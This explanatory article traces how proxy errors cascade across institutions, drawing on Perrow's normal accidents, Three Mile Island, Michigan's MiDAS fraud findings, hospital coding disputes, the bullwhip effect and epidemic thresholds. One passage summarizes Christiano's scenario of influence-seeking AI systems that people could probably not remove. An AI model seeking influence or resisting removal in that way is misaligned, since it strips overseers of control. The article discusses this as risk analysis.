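# Interactive complexity and tight coupling as conditions for cascading metric failures

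## What are interactive complexity, tight coupling and a cascading metric failure?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a certain kind of accident is inevitable in any system that has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex to the degree that its parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or that its operators cannot see. It is tightly coupled when a change in one part quickly reaches the others, with little spare capacity or room for substitution in between. Perrow developed the theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999). Most of his cases are physical systems such as reactors, chemical plants, ships and aircraft.

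Institutions affect one another too, often through numbers. A bank lends based on a credit score that another firm computed, and a ministry sets hospital budgets based on waiting times. These numbers are proxies (or metrics), measurable quantities that an institution acts on in place of what it cares about. The gap between a proxy and the thing it stands for is a proxy error. In a cascading metric failure, a proxy error in one institution causes wrong decisions in others, whose outputs then carry the error further. Some writers on AI think that Perrow's two conditions will come to hold among automated systems. If so, errors might spread through the institutions that rely on those systems faster than anyone could stop them. Nobody has documented a full-scale cascade of this kind, so much of the case for expecting one rests on analogy. Three Mile Island is one such analogy, since its misleading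 readings never left the plant.

### Perrow's two conditions

Perrow classifies interactions as linear or complex before he classifies systems. A linear interaction either belongs to the expected production sequence or falls outside it but is obvious to anyone watching. For example, a crane operator who sees the hook fail knows that the load will drop on the boiler below. Nobody wanted that connection, but it is easy to understand. A complex interaction is one that nobody intended, or one that a designer intended but that occurs so rarely that the operators have forgotten it. They either cannot see it or do not understand it in time.

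In one of his cases, the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* was going up the Mississippi near New Orleans when it grazed a submerged wreck. The wreck was closer to the surface than the charts indicated, because its depth had been charted at high water and never corrected for seasons when the river was low. The gash happened to be where the cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, ran along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. The ship's drawings showed no connection between the cargo tank and the engine room, but oil could spread from one to the other because of how close together the spaces were.

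Proximity of this kind is one of the traits that Perrow associates with complex systems in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001). Others are feedback loops, interacting controls, a shared component on which several others depend, and a limited understanding of the process itself. The trait that matters most for metrics is indirect information, which means that people have to rely on instruments because they cannot directly observe what they are controlling. Perrow treats complexity as a matter of degree. He says most interactions are planned and visible even in a nuclear plant, but the plant has more unplanned or hidden interactions than a bakery does.

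Tight coupling has four main marks. The process cannot be delayed, as in a chemical reaction that continues whether or not anyone is attending to it. The steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack, which means time, staff, money or capacity beyond what ordinary operation uses. Running without slack usually saves money, which is part of why tight coupling exists. When something fails in a loosely coupled system, people can improvise by finding a substitute or putting a buffer (slack that absorbs a disturbance) between the failed part and the rest. In a tightly coupled system they mostly have to rely on what the designers planned in advance, though improvising is sometimes possible. At Three Mile Island, engineers kept the coolant moving with two pumps that had not been designed for cooling the core. One soon failed and the other ran for days.

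Coupling can also change. For example, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it causes harm.

Perrow sets the two properties against each other in a chart with four cells.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
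|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

A dam is easy to understand, but once it starts to fail it cannot be stopped, because the failure of one part makes the others fail. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end, and work can wait while somebody fixes it. A university is full of unplanned interactions, which Perrow thinks are part of its value, but another teacher can stand in for an absent one, students can take courses in a different order, and a dean can retract a bad decision. Unlike these three systems, a nuclear plant has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Perrow classified the systems by judgement and did not measure either property. In the encyclopedia article he suggests global financial markets as a recent addition to the risky systems,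 which brings the theory closer to institutions that work with numbers.

The top right cell is dangerous because its two properties call for opposite kinds of management. Under tight coupling, events move fast and in a fixed order, so someone at the centre, where the whole system is visible, has to decide at once. But interactive complexity lets small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the people closest to them need the freedom to investigate because only they are likely to work out what is going on. Perrow doubts that one organization can do both, and sees no clear solution except redesigning the system and accepting lower efficiency.

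There are two corresponding kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, a part breaks and may bring down others along a path that people could have foreseen and guarded against. Most accidents are of this kind, including most of those in mines, factories and dams. In a system accident, or normal accident, several failures interact in a way that the designers did not anticipate and the operators were not trained for. Each failure may be trivial, and each may have its own backup. Perrow uses "normal" to describe the character of the system, and he expects such accidents to be rare. He does not count the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the gas leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as system accidents, because in each case designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. Dulac and colleagues call his conclusion that system accidents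 are inevitable overly pessimistic, but the distinction is useful even to someone who rejects that conclusion.

### Three Mile Island as a failure of two proxies

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island lost the water supply to its steam generators, which take heat away from the primary circuit, the loop of water that cools the reactor core. According to *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023), pressure in the primary circuit rose until a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The plant had behaved as designed up to this point, but when the pressure fell again, the relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped through it. The reactor kept producing heat, as any reactor does after it shuts down, and the emergency water lines to the steam generators were blocked. According to an extract from the official inquiry, reproduced by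 Atomic Insights in *Was Three Mile Island an accident?*, the generators boiled dry about a minute and 45 seconds into the incident.

The control room had an indicator light for the relief valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, not whether the valve had closed. The light was a good proxy for the valve's position as long as the valve worked. That night the operators believed the relief valve was shut, so they failed to close the block valve, a second valve on the same line that would have stopped the leak. It stayed open for about two hours and 22 minutes, according to the timeline in BTW Media's account of the control-room instruments. During that time, other evidence suggested that the relief valve was open. The drain pipe was hotter than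 normal, radiation in the containment building was rising, the building's sump was filling with water, and coolant pressure was falling.

The second proxy was the water level in the pressurizer, a tank at the top of the primary circuit that holds water and steam and keeps the circuit at pressure. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so the operators inferred it from the pressurizer level, reasoning that if there was water in the highest tank, there must be water below. Devanney's *A Little Background* explains how firmly their training fixed this belief. Instructors told them that pressure and level rise and fall together, and the simulator always behaved that way. They also learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, called "going solid", and the simulator stopped if a trainee let it happen.

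With a hole at the top of the pressurizer, the water level there no longer indicated how much coolant was in the circuit. As pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer and towards the open valve. So the level rose while the plant was losing coolant. The operators concluded from the rising level that the circuit had too much water in it, and they cut back the high-pressure injection, the emergency pumping that was putting water back. They did this because they had learned to, and it uncovered the core.

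Either reading alone would have done less harm. If the light had shown that the valve was open, the operators would have known they had a leak, and a rising level would have looked odd to them. Because the light wrongly indicated that the circuit was closed, they naturally attributed the rising level to excess water, which gave them no reason to look for a leak. Each misinterpretation made the other more believable. Perrow describes this interaction in the encyclopedia article when he writes that the system sent the operators correct but misleading indications. The light correctly showed that a command had been sent and the gauge correctly showed the level, but people misinterpreted what these signals meant.

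Perrow counts four failures that occurred together. Three had happened before, and the crew could have handled any one of them by itself. More than half of the core melted, and he credits the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with saving the rest. Marsh's summary lists no deaths or injuries and puts the cost at US$973 million, a 2012 figure.

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant lost feedwater and its relief valve stuck open, in almost exactly the same way as later happened at Three Mile Island. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, defends the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The earlier event supports Perrow's view that the crew was not especially incompetent. But it also means that anyone who had studied it could in principle have anticipated the combination of failures, which was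 "unanticipated" only because the industry did not pass on what one plant had seen.

### Goodhart's law

People in institutions often try to make a number look good, whereas nobody at Three Mile Island was trying to do that with the indicator light. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave this observation, known as Goodhart's law, its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure tracks the thing it stands for as long as the same causes move both. Once people stand to gain from the measure itself, they look for ways to move it without changing the thing, and these are often easier. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano,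 gives several pairs of this kind, including reducing reported crime and preventing crime. A police force that discourages people from reporting burglaries can do the first without the second. Proxy errors can therefore come from optimization as well as from a stuck valve or an out-of-date chart, and the errors that optimization produces all lean in the flattering direction.

### How a wrong number becomes a cascade

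A cascading metric failure happens in three steps, which an invented example makes easier to follow.

1. A proxy in one institution departs from what it stands for. An automated valuation service overstates what the warehouses in some city are worth.
2. Another institution acts on the number, following its own rules correctly, and decides wrongly. A bank lends too much against the warehouses.
3. The result of that decision reaches further institutions as if it were sound. The bank reports its loans as well secured, and an insurer buys them on the strength of the report.

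Let *x* be the true value, *e* the proxy error and *f* the rule the bank uses to turn a valuation into a loan. The right loan is *f*(*x*) and the actual loan is *f*(*x* + *e*). If the bank lends 80% of the valuation and the service overvalues a warehouse by $100,000, the bank lends $80,000 too much. The bank applied its rule correctly, but its books now contain an error that it can pass on.

Suppose that the generous loans help buyers bid up warehouse prices and that the valuation service learns from recent sales. The inflated prices then confirm the inflated valuations. This loop is an example of what Perrow calls interactive complexity, because neither the bank nor the service can see it from its own position. The system is also tightly coupled, in his terms, if the bank approves loans within seconds and sells them the same day, which leaves no time to send a surveyor. With a surveyor and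 a month's delay, the same initial error might cost one bank a little money.

Many failures that involve numbers and several institutions are not cascades. A shock can hit everyone at once, or several supposedly independent parts can fail from one shared cause, which is called a common-mode failure and looks much like a cascade from outside. If ten banks use the same faulty valuation service, all ten may lend badly on the same morning without any of them having misled another. The test is whether the banks would still have failed if they had stopped using one another's outputs. If so, the trouble came from the shared source. The millennium bug threatened failures of this kind because a great many machines had the same flaw in how they stored dates. Perrow reports that there were many failures when the year 2000 arrived, including in cash machines, credit card systems and power plants, but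 that they did not set one another off. He partly credits the repairs made beforehand, but he also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people, apparently including himself, had thought. A shared fault can still start a cascade, as when the ten banks' bad loans then spoil the accounts of an insurer that never used the valuation service.

Slow drift inside one institution also differs from a cascading metric failure. A school can spend twenty years teaching more and more narrowly to a test while its results improve and its pupils learn less. That is a proxy error, perhaps a large one, and Goodhart's law explains it. It starts a cascade only if somebody else, such as a university choosing applicants, acts on the results and passes on the consequences.

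Many errors also spread only partway. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) cites a man who got into trouble when a machine translation system rendered his "Good morning" as "Attack them". According to the news report it draws on, he was arrested as a result. A translation is not a number, but the authorities used it as a stand-in for what he had written, so an error in one organization's software led to a wrong decision in another. The paper describes no further spread.

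### Where the claim about AI comes from

Researchers applied Perrow's framework to AI before the current generation of chatbots. Matthijs Maas used the phrase "normal AI accidents" in the title of a 2018 conference paper on regulating AI, and Bianchi and colleagues cite him and a 2021 workshop paper by Chan as earlier work on how the framework might apply. In their own essay, Bianchi and colleagues place AI on Perrow's chart and judge it already complex, because nobody can tell by examining a large neural network what it will do with an input it has not seen. They also point to a change in how engineers build such systems. Early machine translation ran in separate stages, and checks on each stage could flag an error before it reached the next. A single network now does the whole job without those checks.

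They are more cautious about coupling. In September 2022, they judged that AI models were not tightly coupled, since few systems piped one model's output into another. They expected this to change as language models became parts of other products, such as a self-driving car that takes spoken instructions through a language model with access to the brakes and steering. They suggest adding a screen that asks the user to confirm, which is a small buffer in Perrow's sense.

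They add two factors of their own, availability and incompleteness. Almost anyone can run an AI model, while few can build a reactor, so there are many more places where something can go wrong. AI systems are also incomplete, meaning that they normally work only up to some level of accuracy and often do worse on data unlike their training data. Incompleteness seems more important for metrics because, in Perrow's theory, accidents happen when small failures combine. Such failures are occasional in a reactor, but a model that is wrong a few times in every hundred produces them constantly.

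The essay is weaker as evidence than as a framework. Most of its incidents, such as an automated decision in India that denied food rations to an applicant who then starved, are failures of a single system rather than cascades. The essay also describes Chernobyl as unfolding much as Perrow outlined, although Perrow denied that it was a system accident.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* contains the passage closest to a cascade among automated institutions. In the first part of the post, companies, police forces and legislatures optimize ever more strongly for measurable goals. Their proxies gradually diverge from what people wanted, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. The second part is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, and in it he imagines a "rapidly cascading series of automation failures". A local shock, such as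 a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, causes a few automated systems to misbehave, which enlarges the disturbance. Other systems then face conditions increasingly unlike those they trained on and start to fail as well, while frightened people make it worse.

In this account, abnormal conditions spread between systems, whereas in a cascading metric failure a false number spreads. The two can overlap, because a bad enough number from one system is an abnormal input to the next. But a false number can also look ordinary, in which case the receiving system is still working within the conditions it was trained for and acts on the number normally, much as the Three Mile Island crew did with the pressurizer level. Christiano thinks his scenario also differs from a normal accident because people would be left with powerful influence-seeking systems that they could probably not get rid of.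 A metric cascade does not require any of the systems to seek influence. His post describes a scenario and offers no documented case or estimate to support the cascade, and he warns that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely.

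## How does one institution's wrong number become another's wrong decision?

A wrong number can reach a second institution in at least four ways, and one error may use several of them.

The simplest way is for one institution to reuse another's wrong number. Suppose a phone company wrongly records an unpaid bill. A credit bureau copies the debt into the customer's file, and a landlord who checks the file refuses to rent the customer a flat. The bureau and the landlord have both done their jobs properly. The error keeps its original form at each step, so someone could in principle trace it back and correct it, as long as everyone who copied it hears about the correction.

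A second institution can also game the number. If a ranking rewards universities for rejecting many applicants, a university can encourage applications from students it does not intend to admit. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and the ranking's publisher will not find the problem by checking its arithmetic, because the arithmetic is correct.

Two institutions can affect each other without exchanging data if they draw on the same limited resource. Suppose a nursing home's monitoring software calls ambulances too readily. A clinic across town may then have accurate information about its own patient and still have to drive him to hospital in a doctor's car, because no ambulance is free.

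Finally, the consequence can return to the first institution as new data. A lender relies on a credit score that is too low and charges the borrower a higher rate. The borrower cannot afford the higher payments and defaults, and the scoring firm records the default as evidence that its score was right. The firm could compare its scores with outcomes every month and never find the error, because the error helped produce the outcomes.

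### Michigan's fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

In October 2013 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a program called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The agency was short of money. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that it might be missing millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). MiDAS cost $47 million, and when it arrived the agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators (Gilman, 2026, *Code and Consequences*). The judge in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (E.D. Mich. 2020) called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees, which are fixed if-then rules, written by the agency.

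The process started when MiDAS found a mismatch between the wages that employers reported and the earnings that claimants reported. Claimants reported week by week, but many employers gave only a quarterly total, which the agency spread evenly over the weeks. For example, a claimant might earn $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lose her job, and truthfully claim benefits for the other nine. Spread over thirteen weeks, her wages would come to $400 a week, so she would appear to have hidden $400 in each of the nine weeks when she earned nothing. Gilman adds that some data had transferred incorrectly from the agency's old computer system. Government Technology reported that MiDAS also reviewed old claims, some from as early as 2007.

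When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to the district court, claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper, and if they did not answer, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly committed fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even when the claimant also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The program could not distinguish a lie from a mistake. Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits long before and, as Gilman points out, had no reason to check their online accounts.

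The finding came with a demand for the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times their value. A wrong finding of $1,000 could cost someone $5,000 before interest. The agency claimed $7,095 in benefits from Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the lawsuit is named, and added a penalty of $28,380. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. If the claimant did not pay, it sent requests to the federal and state tax authorities for the claimant's tax refunds. If those were not enough, the agency took the rest from the claimant's wages.

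An appeal did not always stop this. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, and the agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing system, which sent it back. In June 2015, with the protest still unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. At the end of September, almost ten months after the original notice, it reviewed what he had submitted, declared its own findings void and returned the money.

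The error spread by several of the four routes, most clearly by reuse. Cahoo learned from her credit report how much she supposedly owed. Gilman describes people who struggled to find work because a fraud finding appeared on their background checks, and Carr writes that claimants were still failing credit checks in 2024. Lenders and employers had no obvious reason to doubt these records, since they came from a state agency. The findings also took up a shared resource, the time of the judges who hear unemployment appeals. FOX 17 (2016) reported that, according to a state audit, the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, though some of it predated MiDAS. There may have been feedback as well, since Carr says the accusations disrupted people's search for work, and people who stay unemployed are the most likely to need the agency again. She gives no figure for this.

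Gilman reports that the penalties the state collected meanwhile rose from $3 million to $69 million a year. Anyone who judged MiDAS by the money it brought in would have thought it was working.

Estimates of the error rate depend on which cases the agency reviewed and what counts as an error. Most accounts repeat a figure of 93%, which comes from an early review of 22,427 fully automated cases out of about 53,600 (Associated Press, 2017). The final review covered 62,784 cases and 49,910 people (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

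| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

MIRS News Service reported a total of 43,928 reversed findings, about 70% of those reviewed. One person could have several findings. The difference between the two rows suggests that investigators caught many errors, although the agency may have sent them a different mix of cases. Even so, 44% is a high error rate for a process that involved a person. The district court noted that staff who made fraud findings used the same logic trees as the computer.

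The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended to defraud anyone. By that account, the fraud label was wrong much more often than the overpayment finding. But a few months earlier, its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) had reported that 72% of the reversals so far among the cases with staff involvement came from averaging quarterly wages. The agency reversed those cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to get, so in many of them nobody established whether the claimant had been overpaid.

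The error took far longer to correct than to spread. The agency turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months, and finished its review two years later, when it was refunding $20.8 million. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a further $20 million settlement of a 2015 lawsuit, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024. It covered only about 3,000 people, partly because the state's Supreme Court had excluded anyone whose money the agency first took before 9 March 2015. Refunds also could not undo the bankruptcies, and the scale of that harm is uncertain because Gilman puts their number at more than a thousand in one place and more than 11,000 in another.

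A federal appeals court took a milder view of the procedure in 2023, when only four plaintiffs remained. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), the judges noted that the agency had sent notices to all four, given them a chance to appeal, and taken their money only months or years later. This delay complicates the picture of MiDAS as a tightly coupled system, but it helped only if somebody used it to check the finding. Gilman cites a claim that the agency left more than 90% of calls to its help line unanswered.

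MiDAS fits the definition of a cascading metric failure, but the cascade was short. Its wrong findings led tax authorities, employers and lenders to act wrongly. The resulting harm fell mostly on the claimants, and there is little sign that the lenders' or employers' decisions misled other institutions.

### Hospitals' codes and insurers' cuts

In Michigan the error spread only outward from the agency, but in American health care two sets of institutions now use automated tools on the same number, and each says the other is distorting it.

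Insurers usually pay a hospital a set amount for each admission, based on the type of illness, and more if the hospital records a complication. The recorded diagnosis is a proxy for how much care the patient needed. This gives hospitals a reason to search their notes for complications, and software now does much of the searching. Ambient scribes turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a structured note, and coding tools scan that note and the rest of the record for more diagnoses to bill. People in the industry call the tendency to record more conditions, or more severe ones, "coding intensity".

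Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) argue the insurers' case in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*. They analysed hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for Blue Cross and Blue Shield, a federation of insurers. At the tenth of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, the share of admissions with a complication on the bill rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with a rise of 4.2 percentage points at the other hospitals. Part of that difference arises because they selected the first group for its growth.

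Wennberg and colleagues' figures on anaemia after childbirth are harder to explain away. At the hospitals where this diagnosis grew most, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity admissions. Doctors often treat the condition with a blood transfusion, yet the transfusion rate rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer audited a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions between 2022 and 2024, and concluded that fewer than a fifth of the cases met the clinical criteria. Wennberg and colleagues estimate that diagnoses coded without matching care explain about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member from 2023 to 2024, or a little under two percentage points.

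The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the hospitals' side, attributing the trend to an ageing population, more chronic disease, changes in the coding rules, and the move of simpler cases to outpatient clinics, which leaves hospitals with sicker patients. It cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick a hospital's patients are. But hospitals calculate that index from the same billing categories that are in dispute, so inflated codes would raise it too. The insurers' data give the hospitals a better argument. The hospitals where the anaemia diagnosis grew most had started well below the others, which were already at 7.9%. Some of the rise could be a correction of earlier under-recording, which would explain an increase to about 8% but not to 12.3%.

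It is less clear how much of this AI caused. Wennberg and colleagues rely on the fact that coding rose as hospitals adopted the tools. But HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* (2026), from a trade site for medical coders, points out that federal inspectors had already found an almost 20% rise in Medicare hospital stays billed at the highest severity between 2014 and 2019, before these tools were common. It also summarizes an analysis by the research firm Trilliant Health of six health systems that adopted AI scribes. The share of visits by new outpatients billed as highly complex rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2024, and Trilliant thinks better documentation is the likely reason. Insurers and hospitals in a Peterson Health Technology Institute working group agreed that coding intensity rose in 2025, when the scribes spread widely,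 but Axios reported that they did not yet have good data to show it.

Insurers have responded with their own automation. Since October 2025, according to HCC Buddy's summary of a policy brief, the insurer Cigna has automatically paid for many office visits billed at the two most complex grades as if they were one grade lower, unless the documentation clearly supports the higher grade. The American Hospital Association says that some insurers do this without reading the medical record and often reverse the cut when a hospital appeals. It gives no reversal rate, so it is hard to tell how many of the cuts are mistakes. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* cites a denial figure from Experian, which sells billing software, that rose from 30% to 41% in three years. The wording is unclear, but the figure seems to be the share of providers with more than 10% of their claims denied,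 not the share of claims denied.

Suppose an insurer pays for visits on a scale from 1 to 5, and a hospital's software records each visit one grade too high. The insurer notices and cuts every bill by one grade. A true grade 3 goes out as a 4 and gets paid as a 3, so on average the two errors cancel. But the recorded grade no longer means what it used to, so a clinic that honestly records a 3 now gets paid for a 2. It can accept the loss, appeal every bill, or start recording 4s. HIT Consultant, summarizing a Peterson institute report, makes a similar point about small and rural providers that have not adopted AI tools and may suffer most from automated cuts.

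At the moment this looks more like a contest between two sides, with some spillover, than a cascade. The insurers know that the codes may be inflated and discount them, whereas in a cascade they would pass the error on as if it were sound. The cost does reach other people. Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy PwC that the cost of treating members of employers' health plans will grow by 9% in 2027, with AI coding tools as the fastest-rising driver, though Fortune (2026) notes that AI is not the biggest driver overall. An employer who pays a higher premium has lost money but has not necessarily been misled.

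A real cascade is most likely in Medicare Advantage, in which the federal government pays private insurers to cover older people and pays more for sicker members, so an insurer gains from a more severe diagnosis. The American Hospital Association accuses insurers of treating members as sick when the government is paying and healthy when the hospital sends its bill. It cites an estimate by Congress's Medicare advisers, reported in 2025, that upcoding (recording patients as sicker than the evidence supports) contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. If a hospital's software adds a doubtful diagnosis and the insurer uses it to claim more from the government, the error has passed from the hospital through the insurer to the government, and the insurer has no incentive to stop it. This is an inference from how the payments work. The Blue Cross figures cover commercial insurance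 and the Trilliant figures cover outpatient visits, so neither can show whether it is happening.

### How an error can grow at each handoff

The debts in Michigan grew because the penalty rule multiplied them. An error can also grow without such a rule, when each institution makes a reasonable forecast from the behaviour of the one before it. The best-known example is the bullwhip effect in supply chains, in which orders swing more widely the further a firm is from the final customer. A wholesaler usually cannot see what shoppers buy, so it uses the shop's orders as a proxy for demand.

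Suppose a shop sells 100 boxes a week. It forecasts sales by averaging the last four weeks and keeps enough stock to cover two weeks. One week it sells 104, which raises its average by 1. It orders 106 boxes, 104 to replace those it sold and 2 to bring its stock back up to two weeks of forecast sales. The wholesaler follows the same rule, treats the 106 as its demand and orders 109 from the manufacturer, which then schedules 113.5. A 4% rise in the shop's sales has become a 13.5% rise in the factory's schedule, even though nobody made a mistake. Four weeks later the busy week drops out of the shop's average, and the shop orders only 98.

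Chen, Drezner, Ryan and Simchi-Levi (2000) worked out the general case in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*. Let *L* be the lead time, the number of periods that the stock has to cover, and *p* the number of periods in the average. The firm's order is then

order = latest sales + (*L*/*p*) × (latest sales − sales *p* periods before that).

If sales in different periods are independent of each other and equally variable, the variance of the orders divided by the variance of the sales is (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)², which multiplies out to

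1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*².

This is a lower bound, because firms that also adjust a safety stock to recent swings will add more variation. For the shop, with *L* = 2 and *p* = 4, the bound is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. If each of three firms treats the previous firm's orders as demand, the factors multiply, and the variance grows at least 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 15.6 times. The standard deviation of the factory's schedule is then at least about four times that of the shop's sales.

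If all three firms can see the final sales, the lead times are added instead, for a total of six weeks, and the formula gives 1 + 3 + 4.5 = 8.5. Sharing the sales figures almost halves the growth in variance but does not eliminate it, because the factory still has to forecast six weeks ahead.

This result suggests that delay can harm a system as well as protect it. In Perrow's account, a delay between two parts gives people time to step in. But a longer lead time increases the amplification in the bullwhip formula, because firms must forecast further ahead and so react more strongly to each change in demand. Averaging demand over a longer period reduces the amplification, because each firm is slower to conclude that demand has changed. With *L* = 2, doubling the averaging period to eight weeks lowers the factor from 2.5 to about 1.6.

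The formula also applies only to changes. If a proxy is 5% too high every week, the averages settle at the wrong level and the error passes along the chain at its original size. A steady bias like the one in Michigan's wage data would not grow, but an error in a number that fluctuates from week to week could.

Real supply chains often do not behave like the model. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compares the variation in the flow of goods into American industries with the variation in their sales. Wholesale industries amplified the swings in sales, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries. Industries with strongly seasonal sales tended to smooth the swings, as when a toy maker builds up stock from the summer onwards to prepare for December. The data are industry totals, in which one firm's surge can cancel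 out another's lull, so individual firms may amplify more than the totals show. But the industry-level smoothing is real, and it comes from firms that can anticipate a swing and have somewhere to store goods until then.

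## When does an error spread faster than it is corrected?

The bullwhip formula describes how a fluctuation grows from firm to firm, but it leaves out correction. Institutions also find and remove mistakes, so an error takes hold only if they copy it faster than they correct it. Researchers worked out the mathematics of this process for diseases and computer viruses, which spread by contact and clear up over time. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to false claims that pass between AI agents, and the same steps apply to institutions that read one another's numbers.

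### The threshold

Suppose that several institutions exchange reports at regular intervals, and that some of them hold the same error, such as the inflated warehouse valuation from the earlier example. At each exchange, an institution without the error adopts it with probability *b* from each source that holds it. An institution with the error drops it with probability *d*, the correction rate. If *s* is the chance that an institution holds the error now, its chance after the next exchange is

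next *s* = (1 − *d*) × *s* + (1 − *s*) × (chance that at least one source passes the error on).

The first term covers institutions that had the error and did not correct it, and the second covers those that have just picked it up. With four sources, each with the same chance *s* of holding the error, the chance that none of them passes it on is (1 − *bs*)⁴, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *bs*)⁴.

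This becomes much simpler while the error is rare. Almost every institution is still free of it, so 1 − *s* is close to 1. Two sources hardly ever pass it on at once, so the four chances simply add up to 4*bs*. With *b* = 0.1 and *s* = 1%, for example, the exact chance is 0.3994% and the sum is 0.4%. The equation becomes

next *s* ≈ (1 − *d* + 4*b*) × *s*.

The error grows if 4*b* is greater than *d* and dies out if it is smaller. For other networks, a number *r* takes the place of the 4:

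growth factor per exchange = 1 − *d* + *b* × *r*,

so a rare error grows when *b* × *r* exceeds *d*.

Formally, *r* is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever one institution reads another and a 0 everywhere else. It measures how fast the number of routes an error could take grows with each step. If five institutions all read one another, an error can leave any of them by 4 routes of one step, 16 of two steps and 64 of three. The count multiplies by 4 with each step, so *r* is 4. If four institutions exchange reports only with a central fifth one, an error can leave the centre by 4 routes of one step, 4 of two, 16 of three and 16 of four. The count grows fourfold every two steps, or twofold per step on average, so *r* is 2.

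The count keeps going only if the network has loops. *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026), a paper about epilepsy, proves that *r* is 0 in a network without loops, 1 if it has loops but none overlap, and more than 1 if some do. Two institutions that read each other's reports form one loop, so *r* is 1. If a third institution exchanges reports with one of them, the two loops share a member and *r* rises to about 1.4. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains that *r* can never exceed the largest number of links that any one institution has.

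The condition predates its use for AI agents. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) credits its usual form, in which an epidemic persists if *b*/*d* is greater than 1/*r*, to *Epidemic thresholds in real networks* (Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, 2008) and other work. The condition also holds for many kinds of disease. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) finds that the shape of a network whose links run both ways affects the threshold only through *r*, whether or not people become immune after they recover.

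An institution is immune to an error if it never accepts the same error twice. Many institutions are not immune. For example, a credit bureau may delete a false debt and then load it again with the lender's next file. Immunity does not affect whether an error takes off, but it does mean that the error eventually runs out of institutions to enter. Without immunity, the error can circulate for a very long time.

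### A worked example

Suppose five institutions all read one another's reports, so *r* is 4, and *b* is 0.1. They correct half of their errors each day. If they exchange reports once a day, the growth factor is 1 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so the error shrinks by 10% each day and dies out.

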